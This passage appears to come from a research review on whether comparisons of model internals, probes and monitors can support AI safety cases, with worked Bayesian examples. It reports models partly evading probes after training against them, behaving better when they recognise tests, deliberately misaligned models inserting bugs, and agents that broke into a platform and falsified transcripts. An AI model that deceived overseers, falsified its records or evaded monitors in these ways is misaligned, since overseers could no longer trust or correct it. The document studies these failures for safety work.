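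It is also unclear how much of the tangling comes from gradient descent itself. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can produce partly organized networks if they have a suitable depth and pattern of connections. The trained skull network may also be organized along combinations of neurons instead of single ones, although Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations and still found disorder. They acknowledge that a different architecture or more training data might reduce the disorder.

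### When a marker becomes a target

A marker that predicts OOD accuracy may stop doing so once developers use it to select or train models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Write a model's marker as

$$m = g + \xi$$

where $g$ is how well the model really generalizes and $\xi$ is the marker's error. Suppose the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A model whose marker is 3 points above average will then be only 1.5 points better than average, on average. Choosing the model with the highest marker still helps, but less than the marker suggests.

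The problem is worse if $\xi$ takes extreme values more often than $g$ does, because the highest marker values then mostly reflect error. If extreme values are more common in $g$, optimizing the marker remains useful, a case *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses how the outcome depends on these extremes without assuming that $g$ and $\xi$ are independent.

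Training on a marker is usually riskier than using it to select models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes this argument for a developer whose training ideas produce misaligned models 90% of the time. The post compares selection to asking passers-by to translate a phrase into French, where the first person to succeed probably speaks French. It compares training to putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for saying a particular sentence in French. People who don't speak French will look the sentence up, so saying it correctly no longer shows that they know the language.

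Selection doesn't help much if good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Training can also change a marker without changing the model's behaviour, as the rescaled unit shows. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw a similar problem when they penalized particular features, as misalignment returned with further training. But *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that whether internals stay informative after training on them depends on the training method. One method led models to partly evade the probe, while another kept toxicity detectable.

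In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), three language models remained easy to monitor after training against internal detectors. New linear probes for the targeted property had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.99, at most 0.03 lower than before training. So the information was still present, but the researchers had to fit new probes with labelled examples to read it. The result doesn't show that a probe fitted before training would still be accurate.

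Optimizing an internal measure can improve generalization. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on division problems in modular arithmetic and also rewarded regular patterns in their internals. Without the reward, the median network took 98,000 training steps to solve at least 99% of held-out problems. With it, the median network took 8,000 to 48,000 steps, depending on the version of the reward. These networks all used weight decay, and without weight decay one version of the reward worked in only one of eight runs. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward improves off-distribution generalization.

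A developer can also keep some markers out of training and use them only for checking. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for checking, because how well developers can still measure alignment depends on what they don't train on. Even a reserved marker can lose its value if developers keep changing the training until a model passes.

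## How much weight can such comparisons bear in a safety case?

Comparing two models' internals can help a developer choose between them or decide which needs more testing, but it gives only weak support to the claim that either is safe. Developers can make that claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its uses. Engineers start the case when they begin developing a system and update it until they retire the system.

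### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a main claim, such as that a coding agent will not sabotage a company's software. It divides this into narrower claims, for example that the agent has no tendency to sabotage code and that reviewers would catch it if it tried. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Whoever writes the case should also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. For example, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the agent can recognize the test.

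Proposed safety cases for AI differ mainly in the argument they rely on. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would not cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. That same year, Balesni and colleagues applied similar arguments to scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used tests of a model's stealth and its understanding of its own situation to argue that it lacked the skills to scheme. This kind of argument needs no evidence from internals, but it fails once a model has those skills.

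The developer must then rely on controls or argue that the model would not use its skills to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, sketched such an argument in 2025. It concerns a research agent trained through debate, where copies of a model argue and a judge picks the winner. One of its main claims is that the agent will not become much less honest in use than it was in training. A marker that predicted OOD behaviour could support this claim.

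*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts of a safety case into types. Under its scheme, a comparison of internals would be a comparative argument, which infers safety from how one system compares with another, based on mechanistic evidence, which explains how a model produces its behaviour. A comparative argument can show that one model is safer than another, but to show that the first is safe, the developer also needs independent reasons to trust the second.

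### Choosing between candidates

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a developer's mind. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), it is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The geometric marker of Chou and colleagues picked the better set of ImageNet weights in 73% of comparisons, which gives a ratio of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. If a developer has no other reason to prefer either model, the odds that the marker's choice is better rise from 1 to 2.7, or a probability of 73%. If other evidence gave the marker's choice only a 20% chance of being better, the marker would raise this to 40%, and the developer should still choose the other model.

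This calculation assumes that the marker's errors are independent of the other evidence, which they may not be. A rule that always chose the v1 weights was right in 67% of the same comparisons. If the marker and this rule were independent, a model that both favoured would have an 85% chance of being better. But they favoured the same weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and on those they were right in 84 of 117 comparisons, or 72%. A safety case that counted them as separate pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

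The better of two models may not be good enough. Suppose 1% of a developer's candidates are dangerous, and the marker picks the safe one in 73% of the pairs where only one is dangerous. If the candidates' flaws are independent, choosing by the marker lowers the chance of deploying a dangerous model from 1% to about 0.5%. If half the candidates are dangerous, it lowers the chance from 50% to 38.5%. If both candidates have the same flaw, perhaps from the same training data, choosing between them doesn't help.

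Even this example makes the marker look more useful for safety than the evidence supports, because Chou and colleagues measured how well probes recognized new classes of image, which has little to do with danger. Still, a marker that is right more than half the time is a reasonable way to choose between models that have passed the same tests, since the developer has to choose one anyway and might otherwise choose at random.

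### Triggering further tests

Developers can also use a marker to choose which models to examine more closely. The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built to detect emergent misalignment missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 49 (0.982/0.020). If 1% of models are dangerous, about one in three flagged models will be dangerous.

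Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and the monitor would flag 98 of them. It would also flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Two-thirds of the alarms would be false, but a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing. The developer could run expensive behavioural tests on 296 models instead of 10,000 and still examine nearly all the dangerous ones.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. In the monitor's own test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of its 218 alarms (98%) were correct. A safety case would be badly misleading if it quoted that 98% for a population where dangerous models are rare. An alarm also indicates only that a model is more likely to fail a behavioural test, which is different from being likely to cause serious harm.

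### Supporting a claim of safety

To support a claim that a model is safe, a developer would have to rely on the monitor not flagging it. In theory this is strong evidence, since only two of the 9,704 unflagged models in the example are dangerous, or about one in 5,000.

One reason for doubt is that the monitor's miss rate comes from few independent tests. The 217 dangerous checkpoints came from 24 training runs. The monitor fired at some point in all 24, but a monitor that misses 12% of dangerous runs would still fire in all 24 about one time in 20. At that miss rate, about one in 800 unflagged models would be dangerous.

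A larger problem is that the new model may be unlike those used to calibrate the monitor. Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, so for that model its silence meant nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that the monitor works as well on a new model as it did in its tests, and suppose that otherwise it misses everything. If it flags 2% of safe models in either case, silence multiplies the odds of danger by

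$$\frac{0.018\,q + (1-q)}{0.98}$$

With $q = 0.8$, this is about 0.22, so an initial risk of 1% falls to 0.22%. Reducing the monitor's miss rate to zero would barely help, since the factor would still be 0.20. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the monitor doesn't work on this model, and more tests on the old models can't rule that out. There is also no established way to estimate $q$ for a model that is much larger than the tested ones or learned differently.

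In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers who are under time pressure, or who use AI to write their documents, will produce coherent safety cases that nobody properly understands. They therefore want whoever writes a safety case to list its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. Such a list would expose the assumption that a monitor's error rates will hold for a new model. That simplification may be true enough for scheduling tests but not for approving a deployment.

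Calibration also can't help with a dangerous model whose activations match a safe model's on all the familiar inputs.

### Should interpretation count as evaluation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a model's internals should count as evaluation if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They reason that test scores describe only past behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

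One of their examples shows why the standards are demanding. A model translating into Spanish has to give "the doctor" a gender, and it chooses the masculine. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that causes the masculine translation could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. As with cows and grass, researchers can tell which it is only from examples where the two differ.

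Lee and colleagues accept that many current methods fall short. They cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chats, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also affect several behaviours at once, or have an effect on only some inputs. Li and colleagues' bracket experiment comes closer to the standard because it used a pattern found on familiar strings to make a prediction that results on unfamiliar strings could have refuted.

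The best argument for using internals now is that behavioural evidence is getting weaker. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% in ordinary tests to about 8% after researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. Most markers have not changed the result of a safety test in this way.

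Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

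*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) makes a similar argument about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither its 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions activations or interpretability. Henry concludes that the model's internals seemed unreadable because nobody had read them, but acknowledges that existing tools struggle with long episodes like this one. The incident shows that investigators needed evidence beyond the transcripts, but it doesn't show that internals would have provided it.

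Google DeepMind's team is more cautious about how to use such evidence. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about why a model did a particular thing instead of trying to prove that the model is aligned. The calculations above support this approach. Researchers can investigate a possible problem that a method flags, but finding none is reassuring only if the method would have detected every serious problem.

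Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text in its production monitors, but Lindsey, of its interpretability team, also says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers understand their effectiveness and limits poorly, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

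These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues say what interpretability would have to do to count as evaluation, and the developers' own teams say it doesn't fully do that yet. Neither view justifies approving a model on the basis that its internals look normal.

### What developers do

Anthropic's published assessments use internals mostly to check other evidence. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm, and puts the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely monitoring and security are to stop it. Most of the evidence is behavioural. For earlier models, the report says only that limited work on their internals provides further reassurance.

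Internals have a clearer role in checking whether Mythos Preview behaves well only because it recognizes tests. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and repeated the tests. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic still relies mainly on data from real use inside the company to guard against this problem. It has no direct evidence that suppressing these representations would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

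Anthropic has also tested its audits on models it deliberately made misaligned. The audits detected the problem in three exercises but missed it in the most recent one. That model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file, a condition the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's deployment monitoring detected the behaviour, which is a good reason for a safety case to combine several methods that fail in different ways.

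The company's later reports are organized more like a formal safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out numbered claims, one of which is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That claim rests on four narrower ones about earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the training process and the alignment assessment. Outside reviewers can test such a structure. When METR and an internal team reviewed a pilot report in 2025, both agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

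In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of behaviour observed in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In an analysis of such incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic's account of how it assessed Mythos Preview does not include ranking candidate models by their internals. The nearest published example compares finished models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a score from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews audit transcripts, and an AI judge decides whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge decided that it had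 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This ranks the models by their internals, but it doesn't show which is safest. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of the test changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The score is more useful as a reason to trust the audit results less, particularly for the model with the highest share.

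### What a case should state

A safety case that relies on an internal marker should state which models and what kind of shift researchers tested it on, which simpler method it beat, and whether the marker influenced training. The table gives these details for the two markers used in the calculations.

| Detail | Geometric marker of Chou and colleagues | Monitor of Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
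| Models tested | 14 image-classifier architectures, each with two sets of weights | Four language models with seven to nine billion parameters |
| Kind of shift | New classes of image, recognized by a linear probe | Fine-tuning on new datasets |
| Baseline | 73% right, against 67% for always choosing v1 | Better than seven other measures, but not compared with a rule based on the dataset and number of training steps |
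| Influence on training | None | None |

Neither set of models resembles a new frontier model, so a developer citing these results would need separate evidence that the marker works on that model.

The last row would be harder to fill in for a commercial model. Anthropic says it does not train its models directly against its activation monitors, audits or deployment monitors, but treats them like a held-out test set. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a separate, simpler test for developing a fix, and train on a third set of data. But the company changes its training in response to what it finds, so these methods still influence the model indirectly. For example, it added new training tasks after early versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures during internal use.

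A safety case should report how many versions the developer rejected because of the marker. Suppose every version is dangerous and the monitor misses each one with an independent probability of 1.8%. A developer who keeps retraining until the monitor does not flag the model would have about an even chance of getting a dangerous model past it within 38 attempts.
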